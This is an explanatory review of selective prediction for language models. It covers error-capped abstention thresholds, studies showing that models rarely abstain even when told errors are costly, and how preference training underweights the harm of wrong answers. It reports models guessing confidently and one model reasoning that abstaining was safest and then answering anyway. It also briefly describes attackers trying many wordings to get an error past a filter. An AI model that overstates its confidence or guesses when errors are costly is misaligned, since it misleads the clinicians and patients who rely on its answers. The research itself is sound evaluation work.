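Checking the answers that a grader marks wrong takes little work because there are few of them. It takes more work to find wrong answers that the grader accepts, which can happen when the assistant and the answer key both repeat an outdated dose limit. The true number of errors is at most the number the grader catches plus the number it misses. To show that fewer than 0.1% of accepted answers are wrong, a pharmacist would have to check about 3,000 of them and find no mistakes.

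### Setting a maximum error rate

A clinic that can't settle on a λ can set a maximum error rate and answer as many questions as that allows. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, preferred this approach because it is often hard to quantify how bad an outcome is, such as an autopilot handing control back to the driver. Their algorithm sorts graded examples by confidence and searches for the loosest threshold whose error rate is provably below the maximum. On a standard set of small images, with a maximum of 1% and a 0.1% chance that the guarantee fails, the system classified 78.6% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

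Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, apply the same idea to language models. Suppose a clinic wants at most 1% of released answers to be wrong, and accepts a 5% chance that the procedure will fail. It works as follows:

1. Before seeing any grades, the clinic lists the minimum confidence scores it will consider, say five of them.
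2. It divides the 5% failure chance by five, which leaves 1% for each.
3. It grades 4,000 answers and counts how many each minimum score would release and how many of those are wrong.
4. For each minimum score, it calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the rate at which so few errors would occur only 1% of the time.
5. It picks the lowest minimum score whose bound is 1% or less. If there is none, the assistant always abstains.

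| Minimum score | Released | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 0 | 0% | 1.14% |
| 0.98 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.20% | 0.84% |
| 0.95 | 1,800 | 7 | 0.39% | 0.89% |
| 0.90 | 2,500 | 20 | 0.80% | 1.32% |
| 0.80 | 3,200 | 64 | 2.00% | 2.65% |

The clinic picks 0.95, which gives 45% coverage. The score of 0.99 fails even with no errors because 400 answers are too few. The score of 0.90 fails because an observed rate of 0.8% doesn't rule out a true rate above 1%. The scores don't have to be calibrated, since the bounds come only from the counts, so a poor score lowers coverage but doesn't break the guarantee.

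Step 2 is easy to overlook. The more thresholds a clinic tries, the more likely one is to look safe by luck. Dong and Shinnou's proof requires developers to fix the list in advance and divide the failure chance among the thresholds, but their pseudocode tries every observed score at the full failure chance. A developer who copied it would lose the guarantee. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) avoids the division by choosing the threshold on one set of graded examples and certifying it on another.

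Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, avoid this problem by testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure. On yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to block a prompt, simpler ways of setting a threshold exceeded the cap in about half of the settings. Their method exceeded it in 7.8%, below the 10% chance of failure they allowed. The lowest cap they tried was 5%, so their results provide little evidence about caps of 1% or below.

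### What exactly is capped

Dong and Shinnou cap the share of wrong answers among those the system gives. Other methods cap the share among all questions, which is much weaker. The conformal abstention method of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues picks the loosest threshold at which

(wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of graded questions and α is the cap. With 999 questions and a cap of 1%, it permits nine wrong answers. If the system answers only 100 of the 999 questions and gets nine wrong, it satisfies the condition with a selective risk of 9%. With λ at 99, it would score 91 − 9 × 99 = −800.

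The guarantee also holds only on average across possible sets of graded questions. If many clinics each graded 999 questions and set a threshold this way, their average error rate would be at most 1%, but some clinics would exceed it. A clinic could plausibly see nine errors in 999 even if its true rate were 1.5%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also test stricter variants that hold with high probability for the particular questions a clinic graded.

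Their basic method applies conformal risk control, a framework by Angelopoulos and colleagues. The framework requires a quantity that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The share of all questions answered wrongly meets this condition, since further abstentions can't add errors. But the error rate among the answers given can rise. If a system gives 100 answers with one wrong, and a stricter threshold removes 50 right ones, that rate goes from 1% to 2%.

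An earlier method, linear expectation constraints, tried to get around this by scoring each right answer −α and each wrong one 1 − α, and requiring the total to fall below a small negative margin. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample in which the threshold this method chooses violates the cap. The paper's fix starts from a strict threshold already known to be safe and loosens it by a limited number of answers.

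That limit can be severe when the cap is low. Suppose the cap is 1%, and at the safe threshold the system answers half of all questions with an error rate of 0.2%. With about 5,000 graded questions, it answers roughly 2,500, and the simpler of the two conditions lets it add at most 20 more.

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) covers both kinds of cap and explains when each is appropriate. A cap over all cases suits an organization with a fixed limit on total harm, such as the money it can spend following up false leads in drug discovery. A cap per answer suits a clinic that wants every batch of released answers to be low-risk, however large the batch. The method also allows harm to be scored on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, so a slight overdose can count for less than a large one.

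| Method | Errors capped as a share of | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Geifman and El-Yaniv; Dong and Shinnou | Answers given | The chosen threshold, with a set probability |
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, basic method | All questions | An average over sets of graded questions |
| Wang, Ye and colleagues | Answers given | An average over sets of graded questions |
| Bai and Jin | Either | An average over sets of graded questions |

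All of these guarantees require new questions to be exchangeable with the graded ones, meaning that every ordering of the combined questions is equally likely. None of them applies to an individual answer.

### A cap and a price give different decisions

Suppose an assistant can answer 900 questions with a p of 0.999 and another 90 with a p of 0.9. If it answers all 990, it makes 0.9 + 9 = 9.9 errors on average, which is 1%. A system that maximizes coverage under a 1% cap therefore answers all of them. With λ at 99, the first 900 answers earn 810 points and the other 90 lose 810, so the clinic gains nothing. A system using the threshold rule would answer only the first 900 and keep the 810 points.

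A selective risk of α or less is equivalent to a total score of 0 or more when the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, is (1 − α)/α, which is 99 for a 1% cap. Under the penalty, the system's goal is to make this total as large as possible, whereas the cap lets it add answers that aren't worth giving until the total falls to 0.

The cap also makes the treatment of one patient depend on unrelated questions. If the clinic's staff started asking many more easy questions, the average error rate would fall, and the assistant could answer more questions with a p of 0.9, even though the risk to each of those patients would be unchanged. At the margin, the clinic would be acting as if λ were 9, the penalty at which an answer with a p of 0.9 breaks even.

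A cap can also be too strict. If λ is 9, a 1% cap may withhold answers with a p of 0.95 that are worth giving. Caps are still useful when people can agree on a tolerable error rate but not on λ, or when a regulator needs something it can check. A clinic can also set the threshold from λ and separately test that selective risk stays below a cap.

### Other ways to choose

A Neyman–Pearson rule gets the most benefit from a fixed budget of errors. If all answers are equally valuable, the system ranks questions by p and answers from the top until the budget runs out. If some answers are more valuable, it ranks questions by benefit per unit of expected harm. Bai and Jin derive a ranking of this type for their caps. The threshold rule uses the same ranking, so when all answers are equally valuable and all errors equally harmful, the two rules differ only in where they stop.

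Minimax regret can help when p is uncertain. Suppose a clinic with λ = 99 knows only that p is between 0.97 and 0.999. At worst, answering loses 100 × (0.99 − 0.97) = 2 and abstaining forgoes 100 × (0.999 − 0.99) = 0.9, so the assistant should abstain. In general, the assistant should answer under this rule when the midpoint of the range is above the threshold. After m answers with no errors, the range runs from about 1 − 3/m to 1, so its midpoint passes 0.99 after about 150 answers. A clinic that considered only the bottom of the range would wait for about 300.

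Tail-risk measures focus on the worst outcomes. One such measure, conditional value at risk, can be the average score in the worst 1% of cases. If p is 0.995 and λ is 99, half of that worst 1% consists of errors, so the average there is −49 and the assistant should abstain, although the expected score is positive. By this measure, a single answer is worth giving only if its chance of being wrong is below 0.01/(1 + λ), which is 0.01% when λ is 99. Maximizing the expected score would give the same threshold if λ were 9,999.

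Over many questions, how bad the total can get depends on whether errors occur together. If 10,000 people ask different questions and the errors are independent, the expected total is 5,000 points and the worst 1% of totals averages about 3,000. If they all ask the same question and get the same answer, the expected total is still 5,000, but the actual total is either 10,000 or −990,000, and the worst 1% averages −490,000. The threshold rule leads to the same decision in both cases, so a developer who cares about disasters has to model shared errors separately.

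### When the guarantee no longer applies

A certified threshold can fail when the mix of questions changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a clinic certified an assistant on 4,000 released answers, 10% of them about frail patients. The assistant was wrong on 5% of the answers about frail patients and 0.3% of the others, or 0.77% overall. If a nursing home then uses the assistant and half the answers there are about frail patients, the overall error rate rises to 2.65%.

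Bai and Jin extend their method to this kind of change, in which the mix of questions shifts but the chance of being right on any given question doesn't. The nursing home could give each old answer about a frail patient five times its original weight and each of the others a little over half. The uneven weights make the estimate less precise, so the 4,000 answers would carry about as much information as 1,440 equally weighted ones. Reweighting won't help if a regulator lowers the dose limit, because the old grades are then wrong. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) instead uses a separate cap for each group, but every group then needs enough graded answers of its own.

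A model's stated confidence can fall much less than its accuracy when questions get harder. When Michael and colleagues gave models the lifespan test, average stated confidence fell from 80.5% on the easiest version to 34.2% on the hardest, but the chance of being right fell from 92.0% to 9.6%. Sánchez found a similar problem among Claude Fable 5's answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%. Errors rose from 5% to 11% when irrelevant documents surrounded the evidence, but average stated confidence fell only from 94.5% to 93.5%. *BAS* (2026) reports that large models had reliable confidence on multiple-choice medical questions but could be severely overconfident in harder settings.

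A clinic can monitor for such changes by grading recent answers. But if the error rate has risen from 0.1% to 1%, the clinic has to grade about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. With λ at 999, each answer loses about 9 points on average in the meantime.

Hendrickx and colleagues list deliberately misleading inputs among the reasons new cases differ from the training data. A low average error rate doesn't protect against these inputs, because an attacker doesn't pick questions at random. If one wording in 1,000 gets a wrong answer past the filter, someone who tries 10,000 wordings will find about ten, and can then use one repeatedly. Testing against attackers can reveal such weaknesses, but if testers find none, they can't estimate the risk as they could from a random sample.

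Shared errors are a problem even without an attacker. An assistant that gives the wrong dose limit may repeat the error in every clinic that uses it, whereas a doctor who misremembers the limit endangers only that doctor's patients. Adding a second model as a check helps less if it tends to make the same errors. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites evidence that errors are substantially correlated across more than 350 language models, and highly correlated among larger, more accurate models, even those from different companies. If two models are each wrong on 1% of questions, both are wrong on 0.01% when their errors are independent, but on 0.5% when the second model shares half of the first model's errors.

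Tests also provide weaker evidence when errors tend to occur together. The figure of 3,000 error-free answers applies only if each answer is a separate chance to find a mistake. If a test consists of 300 questions in ten wordings each, and the assistant usually gets all ten right or all ten wrong, the evidence is closer to that from 300 answers than from 3,000.

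## Do models abstain more when told that errors are costly?

A developer who has chosen λ can state the scoring in the prompt, for example 1 point for a correct answer, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". To test whether this works, researchers ask the same questions with different values of λ. Raising λ from 1 to 9 moves the answer threshold from 50% to 90%, so a model that follows the rule should stop giving answers whose p lies between those figures.

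The best abstention rate depends on p, which nobody can observe directly, so researchers compare a model's score with the 0 it would get by never answering, or compare its decisions with those the rule would give at the model's stated confidence. Some models abstain more as the penalty grows and others hardly react, but most of those tested answer far too often when the penalty is high.

### Accuracy scores reward guessing

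Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because most tests reward guessing. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The same is true in training that rewards only accuracy. Developers tend to keep the training methods and model versions that score well.

In a review of ten popular tests, only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there, an admission of uncertainty may be graded as unhelpful (3 or 4 out of 10) and score below a fair answer with factual errors (5 or 6). On SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software bugs, a broken fix and an admission of uncertainty score the same.

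Two of OpenAI's smaller models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −5 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it also gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it was more cautious rather than because it knew less.

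Accuracy scores also discourage developers from adopting methods that reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Its right answers fell from 49% to 42%, and its wrong ones from about 44% to 14%. Losing 7 right answers per 100 questions to avoid about 30 wrong ones is worthwhile for any λ above about 0.23, but it lowers the model's score on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

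They propose printing the scoring rule with each question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams with different marking schemes. If the rule is hidden, a grader can't tell whether a model is reckless or has assumed that wrong answers aren't penalized.

### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tried open rubrics on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added instructions telling the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below t, and that it would receive a credit of t for abstaining. They set t to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 (λ = 1, 3 and 9). In another version, they set t to 0 and told the model never to abstain. All four models abstained more as t rose.

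The table converts the scores to the scale with an error penalty, on which never answering scores 0. The columns for the plain question estimate what each model would have scored if it had kept the answers it gave without seeing any rule. These estimates follow from the model's accuracy and its score at λ = 1. The other two columns give the scores Moon quotes from the original results.

| Model | λ = 3, plain question | λ = 3, rule stated | λ = 9, plain question | λ = 9, rule stated |
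|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | about −0.1 | −0.05 | about −1.8 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | about −0.8 | −0.31 | about −3.5 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | about −0.9 | −0.17 | about −3.7 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about −0.5 | −0.20 | about −2.3 | −1.01 |

Stating the rule helped every model. At λ = 9, it cut the loss by more than half for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but by only about a sixth for Gemini 3 Pro. Even so, all four would have done better by declining every question.

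Gemini 3 Pro got the most plain questions right (71%) but had the worst score at λ = 9. It lost 1.50 points per question, so it must have answered at least 17% of all the questions wrongly. If it had answered only when it was more than 90% likely to be right, fewer than 10% of its answers would have been wrong.

A model may score below zero because it disregards the threshold or because it applies the threshold to a p that is too high. Kalai and colleagues interpret their results as overconfidence, which fits the rise in abstention, but distinguishing the two causes requires a record of how confident the model was, not just its scores.

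### Penalties that barely change behavior

In a test called RiskEval, Wang and colleagues told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100, and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Abstention and stated confidence barely changed with the penalty on any of the three sets.

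The models' decisions were therefore inconsistent with their stated confidence. At penalties of 10 or more, the confidence threshold for answering is at least 91%. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence on GPQA averaged 67.5% at those penalties, yet its decisions agreed with the rule only 0.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues also told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain, but this changed almost nothing.

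In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 models with no penalty for errors and with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, they added "I don't know" as a fifth option. No model chose it in about 70,000 answers, although the models' error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. Abstention was also close to zero on GSM8K.

On GPQA, by contrast, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no penalty to 20.8% at λ = 100, and DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. So at least some of these models could respond to a penalty, but they responded far too little. GPT-4o answered 79% of the questions at λ = 100, when it should have answered only if it was 99% sure, and no model in the study got more than about 74% of GPQA right.

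Models sometimes discussed the penalty and then answered anyway. In one transcript, with λ at 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that a salary problem was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then answered $99,076.92. Mohamadi and colleagues count this as wrong, but it is the correct answer if both salaries in the problem rose by 40%. The example may therefore reflect a flaw in the answer key more than poor judgment by the model.

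### Offering abstention matters more than the penalty

These prompts both set a penalty for errors and tell the model that it may decline. In a study from November 2026, Moon separated the two, using 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each answered the same 500 trivia questions, with and without the rule used by Kalai and colleagues. Half of the prompts also included a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average abstention rate.

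| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, adding that one line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed abstention when the prompt included the line and reduced it by 5.5 points when the prompt did not. In eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, the same increase changed abstention by between −0.6 and +4.8 points when the prompt included the line.

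The 91% alone does not show that the models had become suitably careful, because they abstained just as often at t = 0.5, where any answer more likely right than wrong is worth giving. At that threshold they answered about 7% of the questions, whereas a signal calibrated on the same questions selected 46% to answer, and 71% of those answers were right.

Some decisions can't follow from any stable estimate of p. Without the "I abstain" line, one version of OLMo 3 declined 40% of the questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one, and the average across the 12 versions was 13.5%. A different threshold could in principle change a model's estimate of p, but it is hard to see why a higher threshold should raise it.

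Small changes in wording also had large effects. Moon expressed the 75% threshold in several ways, and average abstention ranged from 10% for a short paraphrase to 35% for one that spelled out the points and suggested replying "I don't know". Average abstention was 55% with a sentence that mentioned no threshold and only told the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

Other studies that Moon summarizes found similar results. I-CALM (Zong et al., 2026) found that models responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. Some of this difference is justified, because the reward affects the threshold more. Starting from λ = 1 and no reward for abstaining, adding 0.1 to the reward raises the threshold by 5 points, while adding 0.1 to the penalty raises it by only 2.4. Moon suspects that models respond to whether abstaining earns any reward, not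 to the size of the reward. That would explain why changing the size had so little effect in the table above.

In October 2026 Kim and Jung reported that an instruction to abstain had a larger effect than the size of the penalty. They used multiple-choice questions with no valid option, so a model that notices this should abstain at any penalty above zero, whether it is 1 or 100. Their result is therefore good evidence that instructions matter, but weaker evidence that models misjudge penalties.

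Measured abstention rates also depend on how replies are classified. For one reasoning model, Moon's main grader, a language model, classed 20% of replies as abstentions. A rule that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" classed only 1% that way. Many replies hedge or trail off without clearly declining, so studies that classify these replies differently can report very different rates for the same behavior.

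### Can models do the steps but not combine them?

To follow the rule, a model has to find an answer, estimate its chance of being right and compare the value of answering with the value of declining. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tests six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and suggests that models can do each step separately but fail to combine them.

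In their clearest test, Wu and colleagues gave models GPQA science questions under a rule that meant answering could never help. A right answer earned 0 points, a wrong one lost a point, and declining earned 0. The models still declined only 6% to 42% of the questions. The researchers then replaced the questions with a plain gamble among four options with the same payoffs, worded in 100 different ways, and the models declined 93% to 99% of the time. The models could evidently recognize that a bet with no upside is a bad one, but they mostly didn't when they also had a question to answer.

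Wu and colleagues tried to fix this by splitting the task into three separate requests. In the first, the model answers the question without any scoring rule. In the second, it receives that answer and states its confidence in it. In the third, it receives the confidence and the payoffs and decides whether to answer. The table shows the six models' average scores at λ = 8, where never answering scores 0.

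| Method | MedQA | MMLU (general knowledge) | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of the penalty | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Penalty stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Three steps in one request | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
| Three separate requests | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

Stating the penalty barely helped, and listing the three steps in a single prompt didn't help much either. Splitting the steps into separate requests helped a lot, partly because it led the models to calculate expected values much more often. In one case, with a penalty of λ = 8 and a confidence of 95%, a model correctly calculated that answering was worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points. In another case, also at 95% confidence, a model declined because the penalty looked large compared with the reward, without calculating the expected value.

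Splitting the task also tended to improve the steps themselves, so this isn't clean evidence that combining them was the problem. Wu and colleagues found that models were generally more accurate with separate requests, and better calibrated on two of the three sets of questions. Better answers and better-calibrated confidence would raise the score even if the models could already combine the steps.

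Moon tested the last step more directly. The models saw a question, their own earlier answer and a sentence stating the probability that this answer was correct. They only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 small versions averaged 0.04. When Moon left out the question and answer and kept only the numbers, the average rose to 0.18, which is still low. The models had also done better without a real question in the gambling test.

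The comparison with a threshold can't be the whole explanation, though. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on the test with a real question, so it made some use of the threshold when it was given the probability. But when it had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention by only 3.4 points, even with the "I abstain" line. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also gave their own estimate about as much weight as the probability they were given.

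In a 2026 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran and colleagues reported that confidence predicted abstention and, in one model, causally drove it. Large models abstained more when the researchers told them to use a higher confidence threshold, but they didn't apply the threshold accurately. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, where a model should answer almost any question it has a reasonable guess at.

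These findings could be reconciled if a model has its own cutoff, which a stated threshold shifts only a little. In Moon's test with supplied probabilities, the final version of OLMo 3 was equally likely to answer or abstain at a probability of about 55% when the threshold was 50%, at 64% when it was 75%, and at 68% when it was 90%. Raising the stated threshold by 40 points therefore raised the model's cutoff by only about 13. Such a model would abstain too often when the penalty for errors is low and far too rarely at λ = 99.

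### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model can estimate p but doesn't act on it, ordinary software can compare p with the threshold instead. Wang and colleagues released an answer only if the model's stated confidence exceeded λ/(1 + λ). The table shows average scores at penalties of 10 or more, with each score divided by 1 + λ so that large penalties don't dominate the average.

| Model | Hardest questions (Humanity's Last Exam): own choice | With the rule | GPQA: own choice | With the rule |
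|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | −0.274 | 0.000 |

The gains are large, but most come from abstaining. GPT-5-nano rarely stated a confidence high enough to pass, so the rule made it decline nearly everything, and its score rose to about 0. On Humanity's Last Exam, all ten models still scored below 0 with the rule, because they gave some wrong answers with very high confidence. On GPQA, three of the ten scored above 0. Their scores are small, but the maximum possible on this scale is only 0.09 at λ = 10 and 0.01 at λ = 100.

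The rule can also lower the score of an underconfident model. GPT-5-nano got about 97% of the school mathematics problems right but stated an average confidence of 81%. Applying the threshold at high penalties lowered its score on these problems from 0.005 to 0.002 because the model withheld many correct answers.

Moon did the same with a recalibrated P(True), the probability a model gives when asked whether its answer is true. At thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the small models answered 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions. Coverage should fall like this as the threshold rises, but it didn't for any of these models with the prompt alone. At 0.5, the score was clearly better than with the "I abstain" line, but the difference was uncertain at 0.75 and small at 0.9. When Moon calibrated the signal on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, it scored worse at 0.75 than always abstaining.

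Enforcing the threshold in software therefore guarantees that a higher λ never leads to more answers, but the score still depends on the quality of the confidence signal. A clinic with λ at 99 should put the threshold in code rather than rely on the prompt. The clinic can still tell the model that declining is acceptable, since the model may then flag questions that the signal misses.

### Why the results disagree

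| Test | Questions | λ | What the prompt states | Effect of a higher λ on abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | SimpleQA | 0 to 9 | The threshold and the credit for abstaining | Rose in all four models |
| Wang and colleagues | Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA, GSM8K | 0.1 to 100 | The penalty | Nearly flat |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | GSM8K, MedQA, GPQA | 1 to 100 | The penalty | None on MedQA, up to 16 points on GPQA |
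| Moon | Trivia | 1 to 9 | The threshold and the credit for abstaining | Flat or slightly down |

The type of question matters. Mohamadi and colleagues used the same models and almost the same prompt on MedQA and GPQA, and the models abstained only on GPQA. GPQA's questions are harder, and a model may find it easier to notice that it doesn't know the answer than to notice a 10% risk of error. If so, prompts work worst on questions that a model usually gets right, which is where a high λ makes them most necessary. But difficulty can't explain everything, since Wang and colleagues saw little response even on Humanity's Last Exam.

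The wording of the prompts may also explain why the results differ. Kalai and colleagues gave the models the probability threshold for abstaining, so the models didn't have to calculate it. Wang and colleagues stated the penalty but not the threshold, and asked for the model's "best answer", which encourages guessing. Mohamadi and colleagues asked for "an answer that maximizes the expected reward", which may do the same. But Kalai and colleagues also ran a small test that stated penalties instead of credits, and the models performed about as well, which is evidence against this explanation.

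The choice of models probably explains a good part of the difference. Moon used the prompt of Kalai and colleagues on 200 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, so the wording and the type of question were nearly the same. None of the four small models Moon tested abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75. All 24 answers that OLMo 3 gave at 0.75 were wrong. The four frontier models had responded to the threshold in the same prompt, which suggests that larger or better-trained models have partly learned to follow a stated threshold. The comparison isn't exact, since the graders and the number of questions differed. Many of the models in RiskEval were also smaller, such as GPT-5-nano and Gemma 3n.

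Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help models abstain when errors are costly. Lei and colleagues compared 20 models on UtilityBench, which assigns each question its own error cost, and found that more reasoning raised the share of questions that models answered. Moon saw something similar in a small sample of 100 questions. At a threshold of 0.75, the ordinary version of OLMo 3 abstained on 69% of them and the reasoning version on 35%. About half of the reasoning version's abstentions were replies that ran out of space before finishing. Wu and colleagues found that stating the penalty slightly lowered o3-mini's score on GPQA at λ = 8, from −1.69 to −1.74, while three separate requests raised it to −0.52.

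Answering more often is fine if the extra reasoning makes the answers correct. But when a model uses reasoning to reach an answer to one of UtilityBench's unanswerable questions, it has usually made an assumption it should have checked.

### Newer models and unstated stakes

The newest models in the four tests compared above date from late 2025. On AA-Omniscience, the factual recall test described earlier, Gemini 4 Carbon guesses wrongly far less often than GPT-5 did, so current models may also respond better to a stated λ. But that test uses a single penalty, so a model could do well on it by always being cautious, without adjusting to the stakes.

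Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. For example, a nurse who asks for a dose doesn't specify a 99-point penalty for errors. The model would have to infer from the situation how harmful an error would be, and Wu and colleagues leave open how well models do this. Their example is the same treatment question asked about an otherwise healthy patient and about one with other serious illnesses.

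That comparison would be hard to interpret because both p and λ tend to differ between such patients. A model could abstain more on the second patient simply because p is lower. A cleaner test would keep the medical question the same and change only who is asking, for instance a student checking a practice exam or a nurse about to give an injection. If the model answered both equally often, the researchers could ask it how much harm an error would do in each case. Similar estimates would mean that the model had not detected the difference in stakes, and very different ones that it had detected the difference but not used it in deciding whether to answer.

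## Can human preference training teach a model how costly errors are?

Stating λ in a prompt makes some models more careful, but seldom careful enough. Developers could instead try to train models to be cautious. In RLHF, human raters comparing responses might pick "I don't know" over a wrong dose thousands of times. The model would presumably learn that a wrong dose is worse than abstaining, but it may not learn how much worse.

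Human preference training can fail because the comparisons contain no information about λ, because raters don't notice the errors, or because the model doesn't apply what it learned to new questions. Collecting more comparisons helps only with the last problem.

### What a reward model learns from comparisons

Most reward models in RLHF use the Bradley–Terry model, the same method that turned judges' comparisons into scores for UtilityBench. It assigns each response y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y), such that

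P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

The log-odds that raters prefer one response to another therefore equal the difference in reward between the two. If raters prefer a response 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 and its reward is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training recovers the raters' preference probabilities whenever some set of rewards can reproduce them. Adding the same number to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, and it doesn't affect λ either, because λ is a ratio of reward differences.

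Suppose raters who know the right dose prefer a correct answer to an abstention 90% of the time, and an abstention to a wrong answer 99% of the time. The correct answer then has a reward 2.2 above the abstention, and the wrong answer has one 4.6 below it. The learned penalty ratio is

λ = ln 99 / ln 9 ≈ 2.1

and a model that maximizes expected reward will answer whenever p is above 2.1/3.1, or 68%. Greater agreement among the raters barely helps:

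| Abstention preferred to a wrong answer | Learned λ | Learned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 99% | 2.1 | 68% |
| 99.9% | 3.1 | 76% |
| 99.99% | 4.2 | 81% |

For λ to reach 99, raters could choose the wrong answer at most about once in 10^94 comparisons. λ would also be 99 if they preferred a correct answer to an abstention only 51.2% of the time, but then they would hardly care whether the assistant answered.

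As with UtilityBench's judges, the scores reflect how consistently raters agree, not how much harm an error does. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that the Bradley–Terry model would treat correcting an obvious spelling mistake as equal in importance to correcting dangerous medical advice, because raters would favor either correction nearly 100% of the time. By the same reasoning, a model would learn the same threshold for abstaining on a question about a film's release date as on one about an anesthetic. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only which response raters preferred can always find the model people would most prefer.

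The ratio is even less certain when raters agree perfectly. If they never chose the wrong answer, the log-odds would be infinite, and the learned rewards would depend on how long training ran and what limited their size. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) mentions the related problem that methods that train directly on comparisons can overfit when preferences are deterministic.

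The reinforcement learning step can lower the threshold further. Developers usually maximize the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point, as *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes. The subtracted term preserves some of the original model's behavior. If the original model answered 99 times as often as it abstained and β is 0.1, the rewards above would lead the trained model to answer more often than not at any confidence above 61%, instead of 68%.

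### When raters or reward models miss the error

So far the raters have recognized every wrong dose. Now suppose they miss some, and prefer those wrong answers to an abstention 90% of the time, as they do correct answers.

| Errors that raters miss | Abstention preferred to a wrong answer | Learned λ | Learned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 2.1 | 68% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 0.08 | 8% |

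If they miss more than about 55% of errors, they prefer wrong answers to silence on average, and the model learns always to answer.

How many errors real raters miss depends on the questions. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants could either trust an assistant's answers about obscure capital cities or look them up. They relied on confidently worded wrong answers 73% of the time. This figure isn't an estimate for trained raters, because the participants were users and were unlikely to know the capitals. But a rater judging an anesthetic dose without a reference table is in much the same position as those participants.

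A reward model can also miss errors that the raters caught. If it can't tell right doses from wrong ones, it can learn at most how often answers of a given kind beat abstentions. With the original raters, an answer beats an abstention in a share 0.9p + 0.01(1 − p) of comparisons, which is more than half once p exceeds about 55%. If the raters always preferred a right answer to an abstention and an abstention to a wrong answer, the threshold would be exactly 50%, regardless of how much harm an error did.

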